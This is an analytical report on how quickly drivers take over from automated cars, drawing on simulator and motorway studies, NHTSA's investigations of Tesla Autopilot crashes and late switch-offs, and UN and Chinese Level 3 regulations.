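Most evidence on takeovers comes from simulators, so it matters whether people respond the same way on a road. Eriksson repeated the Southampton simulator experiment on the M40 and M42 motorways in England and, with Banks and Stanton, published a comparison of the two in 2017. Twelve people with a mean age of 32 drove a Tesla Model S using Autopilot at up to 70 mph (113 km/h). They received takeover requests in the same form and at the same pace as in the simulator, again without a deadline.

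A safety driver sat beside the participants. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the fair comparison is with the simulator drives in which people monitored the automation and did not read.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control: median | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Taking control: width of the middle half of the times | 1.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Taking control: shortest | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Taking control: longest | 25.8 s | 15.4 s |
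| Handing control to the car: median | 4.2 s | 3.2 s |

Drivers took control about 1.5 s sooner on the motorway than in the simulator, a significant difference. Eriksson suspects that people respond faster when the risk is real, and cites two older comparisons in which people operated in-car devices faster on the road than in a simulator, by a similar amount.

The equipment also differed. Participants in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen in the centre console, while those in the Tesla could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk beside it. The motorway drivers had also completed extra driver training for insurance reasons and already knew systems such as adaptive cruise control. Eriksson considers these differences less important than the setting, but the times for handing control to the car are some evidence against this. Drivers did that a second sooner on the motorway,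 although real danger should make people more hesitant to let a car drive. Familiarity and easier controls could explain both gaps.

Eriksson concludes that the simulator has relative validity, meaning that it reproduces the direction and relative size of effects even if the absolute times differ. The main evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road. Eriksson matched the drivers by age, gender and experience, pooled the times from each setting, and sorted both lists from shortest to longest before calculating the correlation. Almost any two lists correlate strongly once they are sorted. The correlation shows that both sets of times have a similar distribution, with many quick responses and a long slow tail, but not that a change that slows drivers in the simulator would slow them as much on the road.

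To test that, researchers would have to vary the same factor in both settings. Reading a magazine added 1.5 s in the simulator, but nobody read on the motorway. The comparison also included no emergencies, so it does not show whether the crash rates and hard braking in simulator experiments would be similar on public roads.

Some takeovers were also very slow on a real road. One in Eriksson's experiment took 15.4 s even though the driver was supposed to be watching the traffic, whereas every driver in Gothenburg finished within 10 s despite being free to look away. The Gothenburg drivers saw a bar counting down 6 s, while Eriksson's had no deadline. A visible deadline may therefore do more to prevent very late responses than watching the road does, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

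### How fast professional test drivers respond

Companies that test automated cars report much shorter times. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, in which the average ranged from 0.83 s at one company to 3.10 s at another. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 s, which is close to the fastest company's average because most of the takeovers came from companies whose drivers were quick. These averages imply that the company with the 3.10 s average contributed at most 14% of the takeovers. According to Eriksson, Google reported an average of 0.84 s over 272 takeovers.

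De Winter and colleagues note that the safety drivers in test vehicles are trained and supposed to be alert. Unlike a distracted owner, they don't have to put down a phone or work out what has been happening. These times show roughly how fast a person can respond when their job is to watch for trouble, so they are closer to a lower limit than to the time a typical Level 3 takeover would take.

The differences between companies are hard to interpret because they could reflect the drivers, the roads, or what each company counts as the start and end of a takeover. Safety drivers also usually step in before the car issues a takeover request, so there is often no request from which to measure response time.

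Much of the public data on test drivers comes from California, which requires companies to report disengagements, the occasions when the safety driver takes control. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, a 2019 paper, analyses the reaction times that manufacturers reported from 2015 to 2017, and notes that only early versions of the reports had to include them. Testing has since grown, and the California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, counted more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Those miles provide more data on how often safety drivers take control, but probably little on how quickly they do so.

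### No takeover times from customers' Level 3 cars

As of December 2026, no takeover times appear to have been published for Level 3 cars driven by customers. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite several studies of how often and why owners of Level 2 cars take over in everyday traffic. Level 2 drivers must watch the road, so these studies can't replace data on drivers who were free to read when the car asked them to take over.

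Few customers have been able to produce such data. Fortune (2024) reported in April that Mercedes's Drive Pilot had reached its first American customers, who could use it only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, in daytime traffic jams and below 40 mph (64 km/h). S&P Global (2026) reported that Level 3 systems in Germany cost €6,000 to €7,000, worked only in good weather on approved motorways and, until recently, were limited to 60 km/h.

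BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series because demand is too low to make it profitable. S&P Global reports that Mercedes made a similar decision, and that customers were disappointed by how regularly the systems deactivated. Those deactivations must have included many real takeovers, so the manufacturers may hold useful records even though the cars were rare.

The most valuable figure would be how often drivers fail to respond to a takeover request at all. Data from a fleet of customers' cars could reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand requests, which a study of thirty volunteers with a researcher in the car can't. A camera facing the driver could also show whether they were reading, asleep or looking at the road when the request came.

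## Automation that switches off just before a crash: the Stanford experiments and Tesla Autopilot

Level 3 cars are designed to keep driving for several seconds after a takeover request. Other systems can switch off immediately, just before a hazard. In 2015, researchers at Stanford University found that two seconds was too short for some drivers to take over in a simulator, even though most had been watching the road. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later examined 16 real crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot switched off, on average, less than one second before impact.

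Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so its drivers were supposed to watch the road and step in without waiting for a prompt. In more than half of the frontal crashes that NHTSA could time, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds, which suggests that the problem began before Autopilot switched off. There is little evidence that Tesla switches it off to avoid blame, as some people suspect.

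### "Emergency, automation off"

The Stanford researchers studied how drivers cope in the worst case, when the car hands over control with no transition. Their 27 participants, mostly students, were 19 to 81 years old, with a mean age of 29. They sat in a complete car in front of a wide curved screen while the car drove itself for ten minutes. They had no other task, and most watched the road.

Then a voice said "Emergency, automation off", and the car immediately stopped steering and controlling its speed. It was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) towards a bend with roadworks. The lane markings were missing, an excavator blocked the right lane, and drivers had to keep left between two rows of pylons while traffic came the other way. Nine drivers had 2 s before they reached the closure, nine had 5 s and nine had 8 s.

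| | 2 s | 5 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the closure | 40 m | 101 m | 161 m |
| Drivers who failed to stay in the open lane | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Standard deviation of lane position | 1.03 m | 0.02 m | 0.24 m |
| Standard deviation of steering-wheel angle | 37° | 14° | 8° |
| Comfort rating, out of 10 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

(The lane position for 5 s is probably a misprint, since hardly anyone could hold a car that steady through a bend.)

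Of the three drivers who failed, one left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit the excavator. Drivers given 2 s also turned the wheel back and forth significantly more than those given 5 or 8 s. The researchers found no significant difference in driving between 5 and 8 s, although drivers felt much more comfortable with 8 s. Some of those given 8 s were confused at first, because they couldn't yet see the roadworks and didn't know why the automation had switched off.

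The experiment is better evidence that 2 s is too short than that 5 s is enough, but it recorded only three failures, all in the 2 s group. If those failures had fallen at random among the 27 drivers, all three would have landed in that group about 3% of the time. Each group had only nine drivers, so the true failure rate with 5 s could still be as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

Perhaps more surprisingly, six of the nine drivers with 2 s got through. According to the stopping formula, they would have had to brake fully within 0.7 s to stop before the closure, so they presumably steered past it. They were already looking at the road, and none of them had to find a gap in traffic going the same way. In the 2012 Munich experiment, drivers likewise needed much less time to follow a curve without lane markings than to change lanes.

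The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 people who watched a video while the car drove itself. The results were similar. Few drivers coped safely with 2 s, most coped with 5 or 8 s, and those with 2 s rated the car as less trustworthy. The video may still have impaired the drivers, because 30 people divided among three conditions are too few to reveal a moderate effect, and other researchers found that video made drivers steer worse.

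### When the driver does not know that the car has stopped steering

In the Stanford simulator, a voice told drivers that they were in charge. When automation fails silently, drivers must first notice the failure, which leaves them less time to respond. A driver who is 5 s from a closure and takes 3 s to notice that the car is no longer steering has only 2 s left, and a third of the Stanford drivers failed in the 2 s condition.

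Even a driver who notices something odd may wait to see whether the car corrects itself, as some seem to have done in Gothenburg when a Level 2 car drifted into the next lane. On a fast road, there is little time to wait. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. Suppose that it is travelling at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) through a gentle bend with a radius *R* of 1,000 m when the steering stops and the wheels straighten. After *t* seconds, the car has strayed from the curve by about

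*v*²*t*²/(2*R*) = 0.49*t*² metres,

so it begins to leave its lane after 1.4 s. On a straight road, with the car pointing half a degree off course, the same drift takes 3.3 s.

Automated steering has also switched off just before real crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an analysis of Autopilot crashes, describes 55 cases in which drivers seem to have switched off the steering without meaning to or without knowing it. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that adjusts the speed to the car in front. Turning the wheel with enough force cancels Autosteer but leaves the cruise control on, so the car keeps driving with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 cases, the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer was cancelled.

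In these cases the driver had ended the automatic steering by turning the wheel, and nothing in the system had broken, so they were not strictly silent failures. But a driver who hasn't noticed the change is in much the same position. NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and Autopilot's design. The comparable systems it tested from other manufacturers paused lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

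### Sixteen crashes with stationary vehicles

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident. The statement about the last second comes from NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the summary the agency issued when it upgraded the investigation that June. By then it had removed one of the original 11 crashes and added six, for a total of 16. Some of the cars had hit road maintenance trucks instead of emergency vehicles. All 16 crashes happened on motorway-type roads.

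NHTSA found that Autopilot stopped controlling these cars, on average, less than a second before they first hit something. The agency did not publish the time for each crash or the reason for each switch-off. It is unclear whether the average covers all 16 crashes, since detailed data on the drivers existed for only 11.

| What happened before impact | How often |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warning sounded or lit up | Most of the 16 crashes, immediately before impact |
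| Automatic emergency braking intervened | About half of the 16 |
| Scene would have been visible to the driver | 8 s on average, where video existed |
| Car detected hands on the wheel | All 11 crashes with detailed data |
| Driver tried to avoid the crash 2 to 5 s before impact | None of the 11 |

If the scene was visible for 8 s and Autopilot stayed on until the last second, the drivers had about 7 s to brake or steer while the car was still driving towards a stationary vehicle. They were supposed to do this without a takeover request. Similarly, on the Gothenburg test track, some drivers watched an obstacle approach with their hands on the wheel and did not act. A hand on the wheel doesn't show where a driver is looking, so it is unknown whether the Tesla drivers were watching the road.

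Autopilot's reminders had not picked up the problem. The system checked mainly that the driver was holding the wheel, and most of the 11 drivers seemed to satisfy it. In four cars it gave no visual or audible reminder at all during the final period of use. (Two of the agency's figures are hard to reconcile. One passage puts at nine the number of cars with no reminder until the last minute, which leaves room for several late reminders, while another states that only two drivers received any in the last five minutes.)

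The agency also examined 191 Autopilot crashes of all kinds in detail and excluded 85, because something outside the car had caused them or the information was too poor. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver failed to intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be that Autopilot was running in conditions where the owner's manual warns of limitations, such as rain, ice or roads with cross traffic.

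### What a driver can do in one second

At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers 31 m in one second and needs 61 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². To stop in time, the driver must therefore be braking fully about two seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If the automation switches off with one second left, the driver can no longer stop before hitting it.

If the driver begins to brake at a distance *d* from the obstacle, the speed at impact is √(*v*² − 2*ad*), and *d* depends on how long the driver takes to respond. The table compares an impossibly quick driver with two more realistic ones. One responds in 0.84 s, the average that Google reported for its professional test drivers, and the other in 2 s, roughly how long drivers with 5 s of warning took to brake in the BMW experiment.

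| Time left at the switch-off | Driver brakes at once | After 0.84 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Hits at 49 mph | Hits at 67 mph | Hits at 70 mph |
| 2 s | Stops | Hits at 45 mph | Hits at 70 mph |
| 3 s | Stops | Stops | Hits at 49 mph |
| 5 s | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Steering would not prevent the crash either. A professional who responds in 0.84 s has 0.16 s left, and even a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², close to the limit of grip, moves the car only 10 cm in that time. Someone who was reading a message would not yet have looked up.

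Full braking throughout the last second before impact would still cut the car's speed from 70 to 49 mph, removing about half of its energy. Only a machine can brake that promptly, so it matters whether emergency braking keeps working after the automation has switched off. The driver's chance to avoid the crash comes in the seconds before the switch-off.

### How long the hazards had been visible

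NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 with a much larger analysis, summarized in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes from reports up to August 2023 and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot had not been in use. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 111, the driver had accidentally cancelled Autopilot's steering, and in 145 the car slid off a wet or otherwise slippery road.

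For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate when the hazard would have come into an attentive driver's view:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

A driver who sees a stationary obstacle 5 s ahead at 70 mph can stop in time on a dry road if they start braking fully within about 3 s. Most drivers in takeover experiments respond faster than that, even after looking away. So 59 of the 109 crashes allowed enough time for a fairly ordinary takeover, if the drivers had noticed the hazard when it appeared. In the eight crashes that allowed less than 2 s, even an attentive driver might only have reduced the damage.

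Most of the drivers acted very late or not at all. In 135 incidents with data on their responses, 82% braked less than one second before the crash or did not brake, and 78% steered less than one second before it or did not steer. In a fatal crash in July 2023, for instance, a Tesla on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at speed into the side of a lorry turning across its path. The agency inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time.

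These figures cover only crashes, not cases where drivers noticed a stopped fire engine and braked, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. Investigators also judged in hindsight what an attentive driver would have seen, and a lorry that is obvious on video may have been harder to recognise as a threat at the time. Still, even if they overestimated how long every hazard was visible by two seconds, at least the 19 drivers with 10 s or more would have had ample time to react.

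According to NHTSA, the pattern arose because Autopilot did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but did little to keep them attentive. The agency linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other companies tended to use words such as "assist".

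### The recall and the investigations that followed

Tesla had agreed in December 2023 to recall all its US cars with Autopilot, just over two million, and to make the warnings more effective through a software update. On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse.

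When NHTSA's engineers tested the cars with the driver-monitoring camera covered, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Covering the camera makes the test demanding, but it is also an easy way for drivers to defeat the monitoring.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, by January 2026. This figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention. NHTSA appears not to have published a verdict on the remedy by December 2026.

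NHTSA has meanwhile turned its attention to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also handles town streets. Tesla now adds "Supervised" to the name, and the system is also Level 2. The most relevant investigation began in 2024, after crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system had not alerted drivers to take control. In spring 2026 NHTSA raised it to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) also describes a second investigation, opened in 2025, into 58 incidents in which cars using the system reportedly broke traffic laws.

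Whether a system can detect that its sensors no longer pick up the road adequately is a separate problem from whether its driver is awake. A Level 2 system has no duty to warn the driver when its sensing fails, so the lack of a warning may not excuse a driver who doesn't take over. Yet the better the system drives, the more its driver comes to depend on such warnings.

### Why would a system switch off in the last second?

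Anything the driver does with the controls can end or override the automation. If a driver sees the fire engine and brakes only half a second before impact, the record will show Autopilot switching off at that moment. In the 2024 analysis, the 82% of drivers who braked late or not at all included some who braked in the last second, so late braking must explain some of the cases in which Autopilot switched off just before a crash, though NHTSA did not report how many.

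Automatic emergency braking could also switch Autopilot off when it activates. But it intervened in only about half of the 16 crashes at emergency scenes, so it cannot account for all of the late switch-offs. In the rest, either the driver did something at the last moment or Autopilot switched itself off.

Tesla says its crash figures for Full Self-Driving, a newer system than Autopilot, include cases in which the driver switches the system off and cases in which it "aborts on its own shortly before impact", according to the 2025 news report *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. The newer system can therefore switch off without the driver doing anything. Tesla has not explained what triggers this, but a plausible reason is that the software hands over control when an obstacle fills the view and it can no longer find a valid path.

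A 2025 video seems to show such a case. Mark Rober, an engineer who makes science videos, drove a Tesla on Autopilot at about 40 mph into a wall painted to look like the road ahead, and the car went through it. The footage shows Autopilot switching off 17 frames before impact. According to Futurism, Rober wrote that his feet had touched neither pedal. If the camera recorded 30 frames per second, 17 frames are 0.57 s, or about 10 m at that speed. At 60 frames per second, the time and distance are half as long. Stopping from 40 mph takes about 20 m even with hard braking, so in either case the crash was already unavoidable when Autopilot switched off.

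Electrek also concluded that Autopilot had switched off when it was already impossible to stop, and added that automatic emergency braking had not intervened. If so, Autopilot most likely switched off because it had reached its own limit. But some of Tesla's defenders suggested that it switched off because Rober moved the steering wheel. Without the car's data log, a single video isn't enough to rule that out.

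The remaining explanation is that Tesla designed the system to switch off so that it could say Autopilot was not in use at the time of a crash. This suspicion became more common after the 2022 findings. Futurism argued that the findings cast doubt on crash reports that seemed to clear Autopilot, including some that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had circulated. This criticism of the reports is fair, because a statement that Autopilot was off at impact can be true without showing whether the driver or Autopilot was steering two seconds earlier.

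Avoiding blame is a weak explanation for why Autopilot switches off just before a crash. NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of this in either the 2022 summary or the 2024 closing documents. Switching off in the last second does not remove a crash from Tesla's statistics or the regulator's. It wouldn't help Tesla much in an argument about responsibility either, because at Level 2 the driver is responsible whether the system is on or off. Tesla can blame the driver for misusing a system that was on, as it did in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, a reply to newspaper coverage of a fatal crash.

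The most likely explanation for these late shutoffs is a mix of late driver input, emergency braking and a system that can no longer handle the situation. An investigator would need the log of each crash, including the signal that ended the automated mode, to work out how much each cause contributes. Even if the explanation is innocent, the design is open to question, because a system that can detect that it is about to fail could keep braking instead of switching off. China has banned such late handovers.

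### A driver who overrode the system without saying so

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on where the road ended at a junction, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving had been on, a claim that has to be checked against the car's data.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes separately from NHTSA, confirmed from recovered data that the driver had engaged the system, but found that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, preliminary findings, 2026). The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, had already given a similar account on social media, adding that the pedal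 was still down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Here the driver took control from the automation, perhaps by mistaking one pedal for the other, although investigators have not yet determined the cause. The automation did not switch off at the last moment. Whether a system is recorded as on or off may therefore not show who was driving. The system may have been driving until just before it was recorded as off, or a person may have been driving while it was still nominally on.

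### Why a late switch-off does not remove a crash from the count

Regulators and manufacturers deal with this by counting a crash if the automation was on at any time in a set period before it. Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which a system at Level 2 or higher was in use at any time within the 30 s before impact. According to Boing Boing (2022), one purpose of the long window was to stop manufacturers from hiding crashes by claiming that the software was off at impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), also covers a driver's failed attempt to switch the system on during those 30 s.

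Tesla uses 5 s in its own published figures. It described this rule for Autopilot in its impact report for 2020, so it did not adopt the rule in response to the 2022 findings.

| | NHTSA's order, Level 2 | Tesla's figures for major collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on at any time in the last | 30 s | 5 s |
| Distance covered at 70 mph | 939 m | 156 m |
| How serious the crash must be | Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Airbag or another single-use restraint deployed |

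Three hypothetical crashes, each with an airbag deployment, show how the two rules differ. If Autopilot switches off 0.8 s before impact, the crash counts under both rules. If a startled driver takes over, swerves, loses control and hits a barrier 8 s later, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but not Tesla's. If the driver takes over and crashes 40 s later, the crash counts under neither rule.

The middle case matters most for research on takeovers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) that drivers can need much more than 5 s to perceive and respond to an unexpected danger, so the shorter window leaves out some crashes to which the automation may have contributed. On the Gothenburg ring road, drivers took about 15 s after a takeover request to get back to watching the road as much as usual. A poor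 takeover could easily cause a crash 6 to 15 s after the automation ends.

Of the 55 crashes involving accidental steering overrides, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. If the other 12 took longer, and if Tesla does not count driving with cruise control alone as Autopilot, a five-second rule would leave out about a fifth of these crashes.

A longer window also includes crashes that the automation did nothing to cause. For example, a driver might switch Autopilot off, leave the motorway and be hit by someone else 25 s later. NHTSA accepts this because it uses the reports to decide what to investigate, not to assign blame.

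Other gaps in the data are probably larger than the one between 5 and 30 s. Tesla receives automatic notice mostly of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A severe impact can also destroy the antenna that sends the data. Investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not been automatically notified of. Many other manufacturers depend on customers to tell them, so their crashes may be missing even more often. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the reports as representative of all crashes, and companies do not have to state how many miles their cars have driven.

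Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. That share means little by itself, because Tesla's drivers probably cover more miles with such systems than anyone else's, as the article acknowledges, and its cars report more of their crashes.

The article's stronger complaint is that Tesla withholds the description of what happened in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information, along with the software version. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. By October 2026, Electrek had matched times and places with local news and identified nine fatal crashes in which the public had not known that a driver assistance system was on. In two of them, the Tesla was standing still in a motorway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind. The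 cars may have stopped because their drivers did not respond, or for some other reason.

In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes in which Tesla Autopilot or FSD was recorded as engaged. Under the 30 s rule, this means only that the system was on at some point in the 30 s before the crash. Without the crash description, an outsider can't tell whether the system was still steering at impact or, if not, when it switched off and whether the driver or the car switched it off.

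## The ten-second rule in law and the proposal to vary the warning time

Under United Nations rules, a Level 3 car must normally wait at least ten seconds for its driver to take over before it starts to bring itself to a stop. This wait differs from the time budgets in most experiments because the car must keep driving and brake for obstacles by itself in the meantime. Researchers in Delft want the warning time to vary with the driver and the traffic instead of being fixed. Their proposal suits system limits that can be predicted well in advance, but not sudden hazards.

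### When the car must ask the driver to take over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment that came into force in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

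The reason for a takeover request determines when the car must issue it:

| Reason | When the request must come |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the exit on the chosen route | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry | As soon as the car detects it |
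| Failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately |
| Driver out of the seat for more than a second, or seat belt unbuckled | When the car detects it |
| Driver apparently unavailable | After no more than 15 s of a separate warning |
| Driver deliberately brakes, accelerates or indicates | When the car detects it |

The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds, the car must intensify the request and add a signal the driver can feel. The car must also stop any film or game on its built-in screens as soon as it issues the request. It cannot stop one on a handheld phone or tablet, and handheld devices delay drivers most.

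While it waits for the driver to take over, the car keeps driving. It is allowed to slow down but not normally to stop. If the driver does not take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. This minimum wait does not guarantee that the hazard is ten seconds away.

### How far the car travels in ten seconds

In ten seconds a car covers 167 m at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h. Before a planned event it also needs room to stop, and during a minimal risk manoeuvre it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². With a speed *v* in metres per second, the shortest time budget for a planned event is therefore

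*B* = 10 + *v*/(2 × 4) seconds.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Latest request before a planned event | Forward detection range required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m (12.1 s) | 46 m (2.8 s) |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m (13.5 s) | 90 m (3.2 s) |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m (14.5 s) | 150 m (4.2 s) |

(The totals come from unrounded figures, and the times in brackets assume constant speed.)

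The last column shows why the rule can't guarantee ten seconds' warning before every hazard. At 130 km/h, the required sensor range is only 150 m, which the car covers in 4.2 s. A car that detects a blocked lane at that distance must issue a request at once, but it would reach the blockage long before the ten seconds were up.

The car therefore has to deal with the blockage itself. The United Nations regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. The detection ranges assume braking at 5 m/s², at which the car needs 130 m to stop from 130 km/h. That leaves it 20 m, or about half a second, in which to react, which is too short for any distracted driver to respond.

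This partly answers de Winter and colleagues, who doubted that a car could detect the crash 233 m ahead in the BMW experiment and asked why, if it could, it wouldn't brake by itself. The regulation requires an approved car to brake by itself but not to detect obstacles that far ahead. Some drivers in the experiments hit a stationary obstacle after a takeover request, but an approved Level 3 car should normally handle that situation without the driver.

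### Exceptions for failures and imminent collisions

The car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. The failure can be in the automation, for example in an essential control unit, or in the car itself, such as a loss of power, faulty brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The loss of a single sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else also makes driving unsafe. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures will make the car start the manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

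If a collision is imminent, the car instead performs an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving without waiting for the driver. The United Nations regulation defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it. The car must continue the manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver has switched the system off, and it may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed. The automation stays on after the manoeuvre ends.

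Nearly the opposite happened in the Autopilot crashes in which the automation ended less than a second before impact. The rule also addresses another problem from those cases, that drivers cancelled the automated steering without noticing that the cruise control was still on. When a Level 3 system switches off, the car must not drop automatically into a lower level of continuous assistance. The driver gets full control, and only safety functions such as emergency braking stay active.

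### Checking that the driver is available

A driver who has fallen asleep can't respond to a takeover request, so the car must monitor whether the driver is available. It checks for signs of availability such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. It must have detected at least two kinds of sign within the last 30 s. Otherwise it gives a distinctive warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 s, it issues a takeover request.

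If a driver shows both signs one last time and then falls asleep, the car may take 30 s to detect that the driver is unavailable, warn for 15 s and wait another 10 s after the request. In total, 55 s can pass before it begins to stop, and at 130 km/h it covers about two kilometres in that time. The car is still driving itself, which reduces the danger, but if it met a limit, it would be relying on a sleeping driver. A manufacturer may set shorter periods.

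Availability is also a low standard, because a driver absorbed in a film still blinks and moves, and so meets it. The United Nations regulation requires attentiveness, a higher standard, for some ways of taking over. For example, when a driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only if the car confirms that the driver is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

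A driver who uses the off switch does not have to pass that test. The car only has to make sure the driver is holding the wheel, or have the switch on the wheel. In about 5% of takeovers on the Gothenburg ring road, drivers switched the automation off without having looked at the road ahead, and this part of the rule would not have stopped them.

The switch must also be designed to prevent accidental use, for instance by requiring a long press, a double press or two buttons at once. This can slow drivers who mean to switch the system off. Several drivers in Gothenburg lost seconds because they released their two buttons too early. However, the regulation also lets drivers take over by steering, braking or accelerating while they hold the wheel.

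### What the car records

Each car must log when the automation starts and ends, every takeover request, every emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre, severe failures and detected collisions. It also logs the reason, such as whether the driver turned the automation off with the switch or by steering, braking or accelerating. An investigator with such a log could tell whether the driver had ended the automation, which outsiders can't work out for many Autopilot crashes.

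The same logs could provide takeover times from customers, the lack of which is the largest gap in the research. They are better suited to finding the slowest drivers than to measuring typical ones, because each time stamp only has to be accurate to within one second. An interval logged as 3 s could have lasted anywhere from 1 to 5 s. The logs are also not required to record where the driver was looking, so a log alone would not show whether a slow driver had been asleep or on the phone.

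### China's standard and the next UN regulation

China issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the automation must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Manufacturers must also tell owners where the system works, what its limits are and when the owner's role changes. TechNode adds that the standard covers remote assistance and replaces a 2024 recommended standard.

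The Chinese standard also sets out when and how a car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), the February draft required the car, if its driver did not respond, to move out of the way of traffic and stop. That goes further than the UN rule, which lets slower systems stop in their own lane. The Chinese standard reportedly also requires at least ten seconds' warning, although neither Internet Info Agency nor Caixin gives a figure.

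| | UN Regulation No. 157 | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, up to 130 km/h | Level 3 and Level 4 in passenger and goods vehicles, except automated parking |
| Driver monitoring | At least two kinds of sign within 30 s | Required at Level 3 |
| If nobody responds | Stop in the safest place the car can reach, which may be its own lane | Minimal risk manoeuvre; the draft required the car to clear the traffic |
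| In force | Amended version since January 2023 | From July 2027 |

A broader draft UN regulation, No. 185, would cover automated driving systems in general, not only lane keeping. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027 and says a few manufacturers are ready to use it. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, the Chinese ministry believes its standard covers the core technical requirements of the regulation's global counterpart.

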